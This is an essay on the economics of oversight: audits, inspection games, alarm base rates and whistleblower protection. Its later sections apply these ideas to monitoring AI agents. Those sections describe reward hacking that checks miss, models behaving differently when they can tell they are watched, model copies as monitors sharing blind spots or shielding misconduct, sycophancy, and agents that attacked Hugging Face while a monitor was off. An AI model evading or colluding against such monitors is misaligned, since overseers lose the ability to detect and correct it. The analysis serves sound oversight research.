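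Holmström suggested that an overseer could save money on evidence by investigating only when the result is bad or by checking at random. Random checks work best when each one is precise. If a check revealed exactly what the agent did and the overseer could impose heavy enough penalties, a tiny chance of a check would be enough to deter misbehaviour.

### The cost of checking

Townsend's (1979) *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* focuses on the cost of checking. One party knows how much money has come in, and the other can find out only through an audit that uses up some of it. This is strictly a problem of hidden information, because the income depends on luck, but an overseer of hidden action also has to decide when a check is worth its cost.

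Townsend first worked out the best fixed rule. The party who knows the income pays a set amount, and is audited whenever he says he can't pay, but never otherwise. Ordinary loans work roughly like this, since a lender seldom goes through a borrower's books before a default. The rule keeps people honest, but fewer audits would be enough to do so.

Suppose a shop makes 100 in a good month and 20 in a bad one, and only the manager knows which it was. He owes the owner 60 after a good month and the whole 20 after a bad one. If he reports a good month honestly, he keeps 40. If he lies about it, he hands over 20 and keeps 80, unless the owner audits him, in which case she takes everything. The owner can deter him by auditing half of the reported bad months, chosen at random, because an even chance of keeping 80 is worth no more than a certain 40. This costs her half as much as auditing every reported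 bad month.

Townsend proved for a simple case that a random scheme of this sort can leave one party better off and the other no worse off than the best fixed rule. He regarded this as a serious criticism of his earlier results. He also pointed out that random checks were already common. Government agencies varied the timing of bank audits, companies did the same with their divisions, and American tax inspectors were said to choose some returns at random.

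Mookherjee and Png (1989), in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, found that random audits remain the best policy under very general conditions. Their policy also rewards people whom an audit shows to have told the truth, which few organisations do. A liar can never collect this reward, so it makes honesty more attractive even when the penalty for lying already takes everything the liar has and can't be raised.

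Audits can be random and still be more likely for some people than for others. In *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024), an overseer shares something out among people who all want as much as possible, but she can audit only a fixed number of them. Her best scheme includes random audits that she targets according to what people claim.

### An inspection game

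The shop owner chose her audit policy in advance and kept to it. Inspection games drop that assumption. The overseer and the delegate choose without knowing what the other has chosen, and each tries to anticipate the other. Theorists have used such games to study arms control, tax audits and fare dodging. A simple version has these payoffs:

- The delegate gets 0 if he complies, gains g from undetected misconduct and loses F if the overseer detects it.
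- The overseer inspects a share q of the work, and each inspection costs her c.
- An inspection of misconduct detects it with probability d, and each detection is worth L to her.

In the terms used for audits and monitoring, q is coverage and d is the detection rate.

The overseer detects a given act of misconduct with probability qd, since she has to inspect it and then notice it. On average, misconduct therefore brings the delegate

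g(1 − qd) − Fqd = g − qd(g + F)

He has nothing to choose between misconduct and compliance when this equals zero, which happens when

q = g / (d(g + F))

Becker's condition is the same, but his f corresponds to g + F here, because detection deprives this delegate of the gain g and also imposes the loss F.

Now take the overseer's side. If a share m of the work involves misconduct, an inspection finds some with probability md, so it is worth mdL to her on average. She has nothing to choose between inspecting and not inspecting when that equals the cost c, which gives

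m = c / (dL)

With g = 1, F = 9, d = 0.5, c = 1 and L = 100, the overseer inspects 20% of the work, and 2% of all the work involves misconduct.

Neither side can settle on doing the same thing every time. If the overseer never inspected, the delegate would always misbehave, and she would then want to inspect everything. That would make him comply, and she would want to stop. In the only stable outcome, neither can gain by changing course. The 2% misbehaviour rate could mean that every delegate misbehaves on one job in fifty, or that one delegate in fifty always does.

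Inspecting more jobs can't make up for a detection rate below g/(g + F), which is 10% with these payoffs. If an inspection detects only 8% of the misconduct it examines, a delegate inspected on every job still gains 1 − 0.08 × 10 = 0.2 on average by misbehaving. The overseer then needs better inspections or a heavier penalty. The quick assessments in Afghanistan may have had the same problem. Even if officers had assessed every complaint, they would have done little to deter a patrol whose word they nearly always accepted.

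The game leaves out false alarms. If inspections sometimes flag honest work, some penalties will fall on innocent people, which gives the overseer another reason to be careful with large ones.

### When harsher penalties change nothing

The penalty F appears in the formula for inspections but not in the formula for misconduct, so in this game a harsher penalty reduces inspections and leaves misconduct unchanged. The delegate would behave better if nothing else changed, but the overseer expects this and inspects less, until misconduct is as attractive as before. Tsebelis (1990) argued that this result holds under a wide variety of conditions, contrary to the usual economic view that heavier penalties reduce crime.

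| Change | Share of work inspected | Misconduct rate | Detected misconduct as a share of all work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Penalty F rises from 9 to 19 | 10% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Cost of an inspection falls from 1 to 0.5 | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Detection rate rises from 50% to 80% | 12.5% | 1.25% | 0.125% |

The harsher penalty and the cheaper inspection both halve the number of detected cases, but only the cheaper inspection reduces misconduct. A board that saw only the number of dismissals could not tell which change had happened.

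Cheaper inspections reduce misconduct without increasing the number of inspections. In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, Rauhut (2015) calls this the *strategic incentive effect*, meaning that a change to one side's incentives alters only the other side's behaviour.

This result requires a good deal of mutual second-guessing, perhaps more than real people do. In *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, Rauhut (2009) tested the prediction in an experiment, because many field studies had failed to find that heavier punishment reduces crime and the game offered an explanation. Rauhut and Junker (2009) reported two laboratory experiments in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* and concluded that punishment does deter crime, because people don't reason as far ahead as the theory requires.

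*Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016), a working paper on tax evasion, objects to the game itself, calling Tsebelis's result misleading because the two sides' payoffs are not independent. In tax enforcement, the payoffs could be linked if the authority keeps the fines, because a larger fine then makes each detection worth more to it. Suppose the increase in F from 9 to 19 raises L from 100 to 110. The misconduct rate then falls from 2% to about 1.8%, so the larger penalty has a small effect.

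Neither point makes penalties a safe substitute for inspection. An overseer who increases a penalty and then cuts the inspection budget, trusting the penalty to deter misbehaviour, is behaving as the game predicts.

Misconduct that comes to light can embarrass the people in charge, so some of them may prefer not to find out. For them, the value of a detection, L, is low. If L is below 2 and the other numbers are unchanged, the overseer will never inspect and the delegate will always misbehave. A legal duty to look for misconduct, like the one White wants for commanders, can be understood as a way of raising L.

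### Committing to inspect

The result changes if the overseer can bind herself in advance. Suppose she fixes coverage at 15% and everyone knows she won't change it. With a penalty of 9, the delegate still gains from misconduct, by 1 − 0.075 × 10 = 0.25. With a penalty of 19, the delegate would lose 0.5, and so complies. The harsher penalty now works as Becker thought it would, because the overseer doesn't respond by inspecting less.

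*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) uses the term *leadership* for cases where the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it before the other side moves. An overseer with the original penalty who commits to inspecting slightly more than 20% of the work should get full compliance. She will spend money every month on inspections that find nothing, and eventually someone will propose cutting them. If the delegate expects the cut, the announcement loses its effect.

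Deterrence can also fail when inspections run out. Von Stengel analysed a game over several periods in which the inspector can induce legal behaviour by committing to a strategy, but only while some inspections remain. For example, if an auditor has visibly used up the year's budget by October, everyone knows there will be no audits in November.

One remedy is to give the decision to someone else. *Delegation as Commitment* (Mookherjee, 1989) considers a government that hands its tax-audit policy to a manager and pays him by a simple formula based on publicly available totals. This can achieve everything that full commitment would, whereas a government that keeps control and commits only to the totals can't. The manager's pay can give him a reason to keep auditing even when the audits stop finding evasion.

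Someone must also oversee the manager. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* examines an authority that can see how many offenders the monitor has caught, but not how hard the monitor looked or how much misconduct there was. A low number could mean that intensive monitoring has deterred misconduct or that hardly anyone is checking. When different levels of effort would produce the same number, the authority can induce only the lowest of them. Increasing the expected punishment can even reduce deterrence, because it lowers the greatest monitoring effort that the authority can induce.

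### Supervisors who keep quiet

Jean Tirole (1986), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, studied an overseer who depends on an intermediate supervisor for evidence. The supervisor can't forge evidence, but he can suppress it, and the delegate may pay him to do so. In Tirole's own version the evidence concerns how favourable the delegate's working conditions were, but the reasoning applies equally to misconduct. If reporting brings the supervisor a reward r and silence is worth s to him, he reports only when

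r ≥ s

The inspection game gives an idea of the size of s. Detection costs the delegate 10, so he would pay up to 10 to prevent a report. Bribes are risky and awkward to arrange, so the supervisor might value the offer at only half that, in which case a reward of 5 would keep him honest. Harsher penalties make honest supervision more expensive. If the penalty rises from 9 to 19, the delegate will pay up to 20 and the reward has to rise to 10.

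People can benefit from staying silent even when nobody bribes them. Silence protected managers' sales rankings at Wells Fargo, and it spared Australian officers the ostracism they would have faced for challenging their patrols. Tirole's condition fails when silence has such benefits and reporting brings no reward. It may be cheaper to reduce s than to increase r, for instance by removing suspicious sales from the manager's ranking before anyone investigates them.

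A supervisor who can invent evidence will be tempted to do so if the overseer pays for it. Tirole rules this out by assuming that nobody can forge evidence, but that is hard to assume in general, since soldiers in Afghanistan placed weapons beside the dead. An overseer who pays for reports needs some independent way to check them.

Information can also fade without any corruption. Oliver Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, wanted to explain why firms don't grow without limit. He supposed that each level of a hierarchy carries out only a fraction of what the level above intends, so that control weakens with every layer. The same arithmetic works for news travelling upwards. If each of five layers passes on 80% of the bad news it receives, the share that arrives is

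0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

If each of the five layers in a reporting chain passes on 80% of the bad news it receives, about two-thirds of that news never reaches the top, even though no layer withholds much. Raising the rate to 90% would increase the share that arrives from 33% to 59%. Keeping the rate at 80% but cutting the number of layers to two would increase it to 64%.

The calculation is too pessimistic in one way, because serious misconduct tends to produce more than one piece of news. If each of ten incidents has an independent one-in-three chance of reaching the top, the overseer will almost certainly hear about at least one. In practice the chances are seldom independent. When the same people filter everything, as with the dismissals at Wells Fargo, ten incidents are no more likely to get through than one. This is an argument for letting people report without going through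 their managers, since an overseer learns more that way than by asking the managers to be franker.

### Effort follows the measure

Holmström's 1979 result suggests that more information is always better, at least if it is free. His Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016), describes how he later moved from studying incentives for a single kind of effort to studying employees who have several tasks and whose firms influence them in many ways besides pay.

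*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) considers a delegate who divides his effort among several tasks, only some of which the overseer can measure. Suppose a bank clerk has eight hours a day and doesn't mind how she spends them. If the bank pays her for each account she opens and nothing for making sure that customers understand what they are signing, she will spend all eight hours opening accounts. A larger bonus won't correct this. If the unmeasured task is important enough, it can be best to pay a flat salary and no bonus, even though the accounts are easy to count. In Holmström and Milgrom's best-known example, paying schoolteachers for test scores may draw their effort away from teaching curiosity and clear thinking, which the tests don't measure.

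This shows that an accurate measure can still do harm when an overseer attaches rewards to it. It does not refute the earlier theorem, which concerned a single kind of effort.

An overseer who inspects expense claims closely and supplier contracts hardly at all gives a dishonest delegate a reason to cheat on contracts instead. The expense claims will then improve, and the overseer may conclude that dishonesty has fallen. She cannot use her detection rate for false expense claims to estimate how much contract fraud she would catch. Where people can choose among several ways of cheating, it is safer to give every kind of work a small random chance of being checked than to leave some kinds unchecked.

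### How well the models fit AI agents

An AI agent has no wages or career to lose, and detecting its misconduct does not change the model unless the developer acts. Becker's account of a delegate who weighs a gain against a penalty therefore probably does not describe an AI agent well. Some models may consider whether detection would lead to retraining and act accordingly, but this needs to be tested.

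Training does some of what penalties do for people. In reinforcement learning, the developer adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Suppose that cheating scores one point more than honest work when the checks miss it and nine points less when they catch it. If the developer checks every attempt, cheating has an average advantage of

1 − 10d

This is the expression from the inspection game with q set to 1. When the checks catch less than 10% of the cheating, training makes cheating more common. The model doesn't have to calculate anything, because training adjusts it according to its scores.

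The analogy weakens over time because d will not stay constant. If the checks catch one way of cheating more often than another, training favours the one they catch less often, much as a bonus leads a clerk to put more effort into whatever the bank measures. Researchers have looked for this effect by training models against a monitor that reads the models' chain of thought.

In an inspection game, the inspector and the inspected party adjust to each other, but this may stop altogether once a model has been trained. A human delegate who learns that the overseer has cut inspections can start misbehaving the next day. A trained model, however, has a fixed tendency to misbehave in given circumstances, and it responds to the level of monitoring only if it can tell whether it is being watched. If it cannot tell, monitoring does not deter it, though monitoring can still stop harmful actions and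 show the developer what to correct. Misconduct also does not rise when inspections fall, so a developer who stops inspecting will not see worse results that would warn of the problem.

AI agents also differ from human workers because many of them are copies of the same model. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 clerks are cheating, and an overseer examines ten clerks at random, with a 50% chance of recognising a cheat when she examines one. She will find a cheat only about 10% of the time. If she instead oversees 1,000 copies of a model doing the same job, and all of them cheat, she will miss the problem in ten checks only about once in a thousand tries. One detection also allows the developer to correct every copy, so it is worth far more than dismissing one clerk. In the game's terms, L is larger, which justifies more inspection.

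That calculation assumes that each check has an independent chance of success. If the monitor cannot recognise a particular method of cheating, it will miss that method in all ten transcripts and in the other 990. Having many copies therefore makes misconduct easier to find if the monitor can recognise it, but otherwise lets it spread much further.

The cost of checking also changes. Logs can record nearly every step of an agent's work, so the overseer pays mostly to have them read, whereas Townsend's lender pays to discover what happened. If software can read the logs cheaply, c falls and coverage can approach 100%. Automatic monitoring also eases the commitment problem, because a monitor that runs by default keeps checking even after a year without a discovery. But people can still leave it switched off, as happened at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face, and even full coverage achieves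 little if the monitor misses nearly all misbehaviour.

When the reader is an AI model, it takes the place of Tirole's intermediate supervisor, and the arrangement can fail without a bribe. A monitor that is a copy of the model it watches may share the disposition that led to the misconduct, or fail to recognise that anything is wrong. Wijk and colleagues had this concern about the copies of GPT-5.6 Sol they used as readers. Tirole's remedy, a reward for honest reporting, has no obvious equivalent except in how the developer trains the monitor. However, the overseer can compare several monitors from different developers or have people read some of the transcripts.

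Williamson's problem, that information is lost as it passes up through layers of managers, may turn out to be easier, because a log can go directly to the head of a company or to an outside investigator. But the head of the company will probably ask for a summary, which could also leave out information that matters.

### Does delegation to AI defeat oversight altogether?

A more pessimistic view is that these theories fail completely when the delegate is an AI agent. Aradhyamath (2026), in *Opacity, Sycophancy, and the AI Governance Gap*, a short contribution to the Americas Conference on Information Systems, argues that delegation depends on two assumptions that are false for AI: that overseers can observe what the delegate is doing, and that the delegate will speak up when something is wrong.

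According to Aradhyamath, observation fails because deep neural networks are opaque. Contracts can narrow the information gap between an employer and an employee, but an AI model's opacity is part of its structure. The model also fails to speak up because of *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, which developers can create by training models on human approval. Economists worry about a delegate whose aims differ from the overseer's, but a sycophantic model is too agreeable to tell the overseer she is mistaken. Finally, people tend to accept a machine's output without properly evaluating it, which psychologists call *automation bias*. A flawed instruction can then go unchallenged and produce a result that everyone accepts.

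The claim about opacity is the weakest step in the argument. In Holmström's model, the overseer can't see into the delegate's mind either. She needs only evidence that is more or less likely depending on what the delegate did, and an AI agent's log contains plenty of it. For example, a reader can find the command that deleted a file without understanding the neural network that issued the command.

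Sycophancy is an obstacle to self-reporting, though human subordinates also tell their superiors what they want to hear. Aradhyamath's argument needs the stronger claim that sycophancy prevents correction altogether. An overseer can ask a separate model to review the work without telling it what the user hoped for, which removes one reason to agree. Automation bias is harder to deal with, because research that Aradhyamath cites suggests that awareness does not cure it. Random audits could help if the auditor has to check the work against an independent source before seeing the agent's account of it.

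These replies work best against each failure separately, but Aradhyamath's main point is that the failures occur together. An agreeable agent produces a reassuring summary, a busy supervisor accepts it, and nobody opens the log, so recording more detail doesn't help. The argument is a reason to keep the three safeguards independent, which is a much more modest conclusion than that every route to correction has closed.

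One gap in the economic theory is that Holmström assumed the overseer knows how likely each signal is under good and bad conduct. A bank with decades of records has some idea how many legitimate accounts stay empty. For an AI model released last month, nobody has much idea how often the chain of thought looks suspicious when the model behaved well, or looks clean when it misbehaved, so the overseer doesn't yet know how to interpret the signal, even if it is informative. She can begin to estimate these rates by testing the monitor on transcripts in which she already knows whether the agent misbehaved.

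## The arithmetic of detecting rare misconduct

Suppose this testing shows the overseer that her monitor flags 90% of the sessions in which an AI agent misbehaves and 1% of those in which it behaves properly. A session is one run of an agent on one task. She uses the monitor on a million sessions, 100 of which involve misconduct, so the *base rate* of misconduct, its share of all sessions, is 0.01%.

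The monitor flags 90 of the 100 bad sessions. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 good ones, or about 10,000. Fewer than 1% of its flags are right. Statisticians call this share the monitor's *precision*. If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate, then

precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)a)

When b is tiny, the false alarms swamp everything else unless a is tiny too.

### Why most alarms are false

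*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far too high when they first meet this problem, because they overlook the base rate.

Axelsson then considered a small computer network with two attempted break-ins a day. Its logs contain a million records a day, which he grouped into 100,000 events. Even a detector that caught every attempt would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, staff would get about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of alarms would be real.

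The table applies the same reasoning to the million agent sessions.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Bad sessions flagged | Good sessions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | about 10,000 | 1% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |
| 50% | 0.01% | 50 | about 100 | 33% |

Lowering the false-alarm rate improves precision a great deal, but even perfect detection hardly improves it. The false-alarm rate and the detection rate are usually linked. Many monitors score each session and flag those that reach a threshold the overseer sets. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also lets more misconduct go undetected.

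A monitor with a precision of 0.9% can still be useful, because a session it flags is about 90 times as likely to be bad as one picked at random. The overseer has to check about 112 flags for each bad session she finds, which takes a little over nine hours at five minutes a flag. That time would be well spent if it prevented a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but it would be a lot to spend on finding an agent that had only skipped a test.

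The harder problem is keeping people's attention. Axelsson cites research on power station and paper mill operators suggesting that most would stop trusting a device long before 99% of its alarms were false. He thought even 50% was probably too many. He also repeats old security lore that a burglar should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

### Adding a second check

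The overseer could send everything the monitor flags to a second check with the same error rates. If the two checks make errors independently, the second flags 81 of the 90 bad sessions and about 100 of the 10,000 good ones. Precision rises from under 1% to 45%, but the overseer now misses 19 bad sessions instead of 10.

She could also run both checks on every session and investigate any session that either one flags. That would find 99 of the bad sessions but also raise almost 20,000 false alarms.

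Both results depend heavily on the two checks making independent errors. If a user asks an agent to clear a disk, the deletion of thousands of files may cause a false alarm in any monitor that reads the log. If the second check repeats 10% of the first one's false alarms, instead of 1%, about 1,000 good sessions remain and precision is only 7.5%. Shared blind spots are similarly harmful when the overseer investigates anything that either check flags. An independent second check would catch nine of the ten bad sessions that the monitor missed, but one that shared all the monitor's blind spots would catch none.

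AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

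For a monitor that answers only "bad" or "fine", two wrong answers are always the same. What matters is how often two monitors go wrong on the same session. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that, for yes-or-no judgements, comes down to

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

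Two monitors that are each right on 90% of sessions would agree on 82% of them if their errors were independent, with both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity score is 0.5, halfway between independence and complete overlap. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

They also found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. One judge, a Qwen model from Alibaba, rated a small Qwen model correct on 71% of questions and a larger Meta model correct on 67%, although the Meta model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% against 41%.

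A monitor from a different developer can still make many of the same mistakes as the model it checks, which limits how much it helps. Kim and colleagues estimate that sharing a developer raised models' agreement on wrong answers by only about two percentage points on the smaller of the two leaderboards they studied. On the larger one, it added about seven points, and sharing an architecture added another eight. Accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies. These figures come from exam questions, so they can't be applied to misconduct, where a model might also have a reason to hide misconduct by its own copies.

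A check that uses different evidence, such as comparing the files before and after a session, is probably more useful than having another model read the same log.

### Reading a sample

If the overseer has people read 1% of the sessions, chosen at random, they will read 10,000. Each bad session has a 99% chance of escaping the sample, so the probability that the sample contains at least one of the 100 is

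1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

If readers notice only half of the misconduct in the sessions they read, the chance that they find any falls to 39%. For a 95% chance of including at least one bad session, a supervisor needs to sample about 3% of the sessions, or 30,000.

If one session in a million is bad, a random 1% sample has a 1% chance of including it. Sampling is therefore good at finding misconduct that recurs across many sessions, but it will probably miss a single disaster. An overseer who fears one catastrophic act needs something that examines every session, even if crudely.

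She can improve her chances by sampling more heavily where misconduct is likelier. Suppose 80 of the 100 bad sessions are among the 100,000 in which agents had access to passwords. Reading 10,000 of those sessions would turn up about eight bad ones, compared with about one if she drew the 10,000 from the full million. But she would learn nothing about the other 900,000, so she should still take some of the sample from them.

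### When a search finds nothing

Now suppose that people read 3,000 randomly chosen sessions and all of them are clean. The *rule of three* gives an upper limit for the true rate of misconduct. If n cases contain no events, the limit at 95% confidence is

3 / n

If a sample of n sessions contains no misconduct, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is about 3/n, or 0.1% for 3,000 sessions. At that rate, a sample would be clean only about 5% of the time. If the true rate is p, the chance that all n sessions are clean is (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. The approximation works well for samples larger than about 30.

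A limit of 0.1% still allows 1,000 bad sessions in the million, ten times the actual number. The overseer would need 30,000 clean sessions to bring the limit down to the true rate of 0.01%.

The rule also assumes that readers notice all misconduct. If they notice only a share d of it, the limit becomes 3/(nd). Readers who notice half can rule out only rates above 0.2%.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty with side effects. When a trial reports none, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing trials, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long. *Missing data as data* makes a related point about burglary. If 99% of a city's people answer a survey and report no burglaries, that is much better evidence that burglary is rare than if only 10% answer and report none. The people who didn't answer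 may also differ from those who did, and the rule of three can't correct for this because it assumes a random sample.

A report that no misconduct was found means little unless it also gives the share of activity monitored and the share of misconduct the monitoring catches. OpenAI monitored tens of millions of sessions of its internal coding agents over five months, according to the trade news site IT Brief UK. About 1,000 sessions raised alerts of moderate severity, many because staff had deliberately provoked the misbehaviour. No real session raised an alert at the highest level, which OpenAI reserved for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

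The low number of alerts suggests that a monitor can have a false-alarm rate far below 1%. The absence of the most severe alerts is harder to interpret. If the monitor catches every case of scheming, 20 million clean sessions put the rate below one in six million. If it catches a tenth of them, the upper limit is about one in 670,000, which is still reassuring. If it can't recognise competent scheming at all, the sessions set no upper limit. They also provide no evidence about work the monitor didn't cover, such as the cyber tests from which agents attacked Hugging Face.

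The gap is even larger before a model's release, because developers can test thousands of queries but users may send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes estimating how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, then using the pattern among the riskiest ones to forecast what a much larger number of queries would produce. This uses information from near misses that a count of failures would leave out, but it works only if the test queries resemble the ones that users will send.

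### Estimating how much everyone missed

The most direct method is to plant known cases. Suppose the overseer adds 200 staged bad sessions to the million and the monitor flags 180 of them, a detection rate of about 90%. If it also flags 90 unstaged bad sessions, and reviewers confirm them, she can estimate the real total at 90/0.9 = 100, of which the monitor missed ten.

Staged cases are limited to the kinds of misconduct people have thought of. If real misconduct is subtler than the staged kind and the monitor catches only 45% of it, the true total is 200. Reviewers also must not be able to tell which cases are staged, or they will treat those cases differently.

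*Capture and recapture* avoids staging anything. Biologists use it to count the fish in a lake: they catch some, mark them, release them, and later see how many of a second catch have marks. An overseer can do the same with two detectors that work separately. Say the monitor finds 90 bad sessions and employees independently report 20, of which 18 are among the monitor's 90. The monitor caught 18 of the employees' 20, or 90%, so its 90 finds are probably about 90% of the total:

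90 × 20 / 18 = 100

Together the two detectors found 92 different sessions, so about eight escaped both.

The method again needs independence, and the estimate can be badly wrong without it. Suppose there are 300 bad sessions, 100 conspicuous and 200 subtle. If neither the monitor nor the employees ever notice the subtle ones, the counts could be the same as before. The estimate would still be 100, and the overseer would have no hint of the other 200. The estimate will be too high if employees don't bother to report sessions they know the monitor has flagged, because the overlap will then be too small.

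OpenAI made a simple comparison of this kind and, according to IT Brief UK, said that its monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, along with some they had not reported. Capture and recapture would put the number of undetected cases at zero, but this estimate could be too low because employees mostly notice overt misbehaviour, which is also the easiest kind for a monitor to catch. The estimate would also be unreliable if there were few reports. If employees had made only ten, a monitor that missed a quarter of such cases would still have a 6% chance of catching all ten.

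An overseer can also estimate how much misconduct goes undetected by comparing results before and after a sudden change in scrutiny. If an ordinary review of last month's sessions found 20 bad ones, and a much more thorough review of the same sessions finds 50, the ordinary review caught at most 40%. Economists have used sudden changes in scrutiny to estimate undetected corporate fraud. People may change their behaviour when they notice the extra attention, but stored logs avoid this problem because an overseer can run a new monitor on sessions that finished months ago. If she compares different months, though, a new model or a new kind of work could also explain a jump in the numbers.

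### Asking people who fear exposure

Some misconduct leaves no useful record, and only its victims or witnesses can report it. They may keep quiet if they expect a manager to find out and retaliate. An overseer who wants to know how common the misconduct is can make it safer for them to answer by adding noise to their responses.

Suppose she surveys 1,000 workers about whether their manager has threatened them, and 100 answer "yes". The survey software records every "yes" correctly but changes 20% of the "no" answers, chosen at random, to "yes". That adds 180 to the 100 real ones, so 28% of the records are "yes". Anyone who knows the rule can recover the true share:

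(0.28 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.10

A recorded "yes" does not prove that the worker said "yes", because 180 of the 280 recorded "yes" answers come from workers who said "no". The protection is incomplete, though, because a recorded "yes" raises the probability that the worker said "yes" from 10%, the rate among all workers, to 36%.

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, call this *hard garbling*. They tried it with garment workers in Bangladesh, and it produced many more reports of harassment than direct questions did. In their model, a frightened worker might be more willing to speak because a recorded "yes" is weaker evidence against her, and because answering "no" no longer guarantees her a clean record.

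The noise makes the estimate less precise. In the example, chance variation in the number of altered answers would typically shift the result by about 1.5 percentage points either way, which is tolerable if the true share is 10% but far too much if it is 1%. Boudreau and colleagues therefore fixed in advance the number of surveys selected for alteration, at two in every ten. The software leaves a selected survey unchanged if the answer is already "yes". With a true share of 10%, this method reduces the typical error to about half a percentage point. It also weakens workers' protection slightly. If five of ten recorded answers are "yes" and the manager knows that the software changed at most two, the manager can conclude that at least three workers complained.

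*Randomised response*, an older method that Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, has respondents do the randomising themselves. A respondent might roll a die in private and, depending on the number, answer either the sensitive question or a harmless one. But a frightened respondent can ignore the die and give the safest answer. Chassang and Zehnder (2024) show in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* that, in theory, randomised response is therefore no better than asking directly when people fear retaliation. In their laboratory experiments, it did better than the theory predicted. Hard garbling beat direct questions, as expected, though false accusations introduced a small, persistent bias into estimates of how much the survey design helped.

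Nobody yet knows the best share of answers to change. A higher share protects people better but adds more noise. *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale*, a registered trial with workers at several Bangladeshi suppliers, is designed to compare higher and lower shares.

### Acting without revealing who spoke

Keeping a witness's answers secret doesn't protect her if the overseer's next step reveals what she said. In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019) study an overseer who relies on a witness's reports to decide when to intervene against a delegate. The delegate can credibly threaten to retaliate against the witness if the overseer intervenes.

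If head office inspects a workshop after every complaint and at no other time, it can stop receiving complaints. Suppose only one worker could have seen the misconduct. The manager can infer from an inspection that she reported it, so he can threaten to punish her if one takes place. If she believes him, she stays silent, no inspection follows, and he never has to carry out the threat.

The remedy is to make inspections depend less on complaints. Suppose head office inspects 20% of workshops without a complaint and 70% of those with one. A complaint then raises the worker's risk of retaliation by 50 percentage points instead of 100, so the same threat deters her half as much. The threat also becomes harder for the manager to maintain, because he must either punish her after some inspections she did not cause or reveal that he was bluffing.

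Ignoring 30% of complaints is hard to defend when someone may be in danger. Head office could achieve the same 50-point difference by inspecting every workshop with a complaint and half of the others, but this would require many more inspections. It would also have to continue the routine inspections even when they found nothing, because they conceal which inspections follow a complaint.

Intimidation also makes complaint counts hard to interpret. A workshop may have no complaints because its manager is decent or because workers are too afraid to complain. If complaints rise after head office starts its random inspections, the most likely explanation may be that workers feel safer complaining, and misconduct could be falling at the same time.

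## Field experiments on audits, monitoring and reporting

If detected cases fall after an overseer changes how she checks, people may be behaving better or the new check may be missing more misconduct. A field experiment can separate these explanations if researchers randomly choose where to introduce the new check, then measure misconduct both there and elsewhere by a method that does not rely on it. Such an independent measure is usually harder to arrange than the random assignment, and can require digging up a road to check the materials used.

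### Village roads in Indonesia

In 2003, some 600 villages in East and Central Java were about to surface dirt roads with sand, rock and gravel. A national programme, supported by a World Bank loan, gave a typical village about $8,800, which more than doubled the village government's usual annual spending. Elected village teams bought the materials and hired the workers.

Before building began, Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, had the government's audit agency promise nearly half of these villages that it would audit their road. The others faced the usual chance of an audit, about 4%. Olken assigned whole subdistricts to one group or the other, because officials might have become more careful if they heard that auditors were coming to a neighbouring village.

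Olken measured missing money separately from the audits, as the difference between what the village claimed to have spent on a road and what the road should have cost. To calculate that cost, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road to estimate how much material it contained, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Because some sand always blows off the truck, Olken also built four short roads to measure how much material is lost without theft.

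In villages with the usual chance of an audit, 27.7% of the spending on roads was missing, compared with 19.2% where an audit was certain. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time, and the estimate shrinks to 4.8 points when Olken compares only subdistricts in the same district with the same experience of the programme. The result is firmer when he includes culverts, retaining walls and other small works, with a gap of about nine points whichever way he calculates it.

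The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than the auditors' visits. Auditors visited one village in each subdistrict during construction, and those villages did no better than villages still waiting for an audit. The final audits took place only after the engineers had finished measuring.

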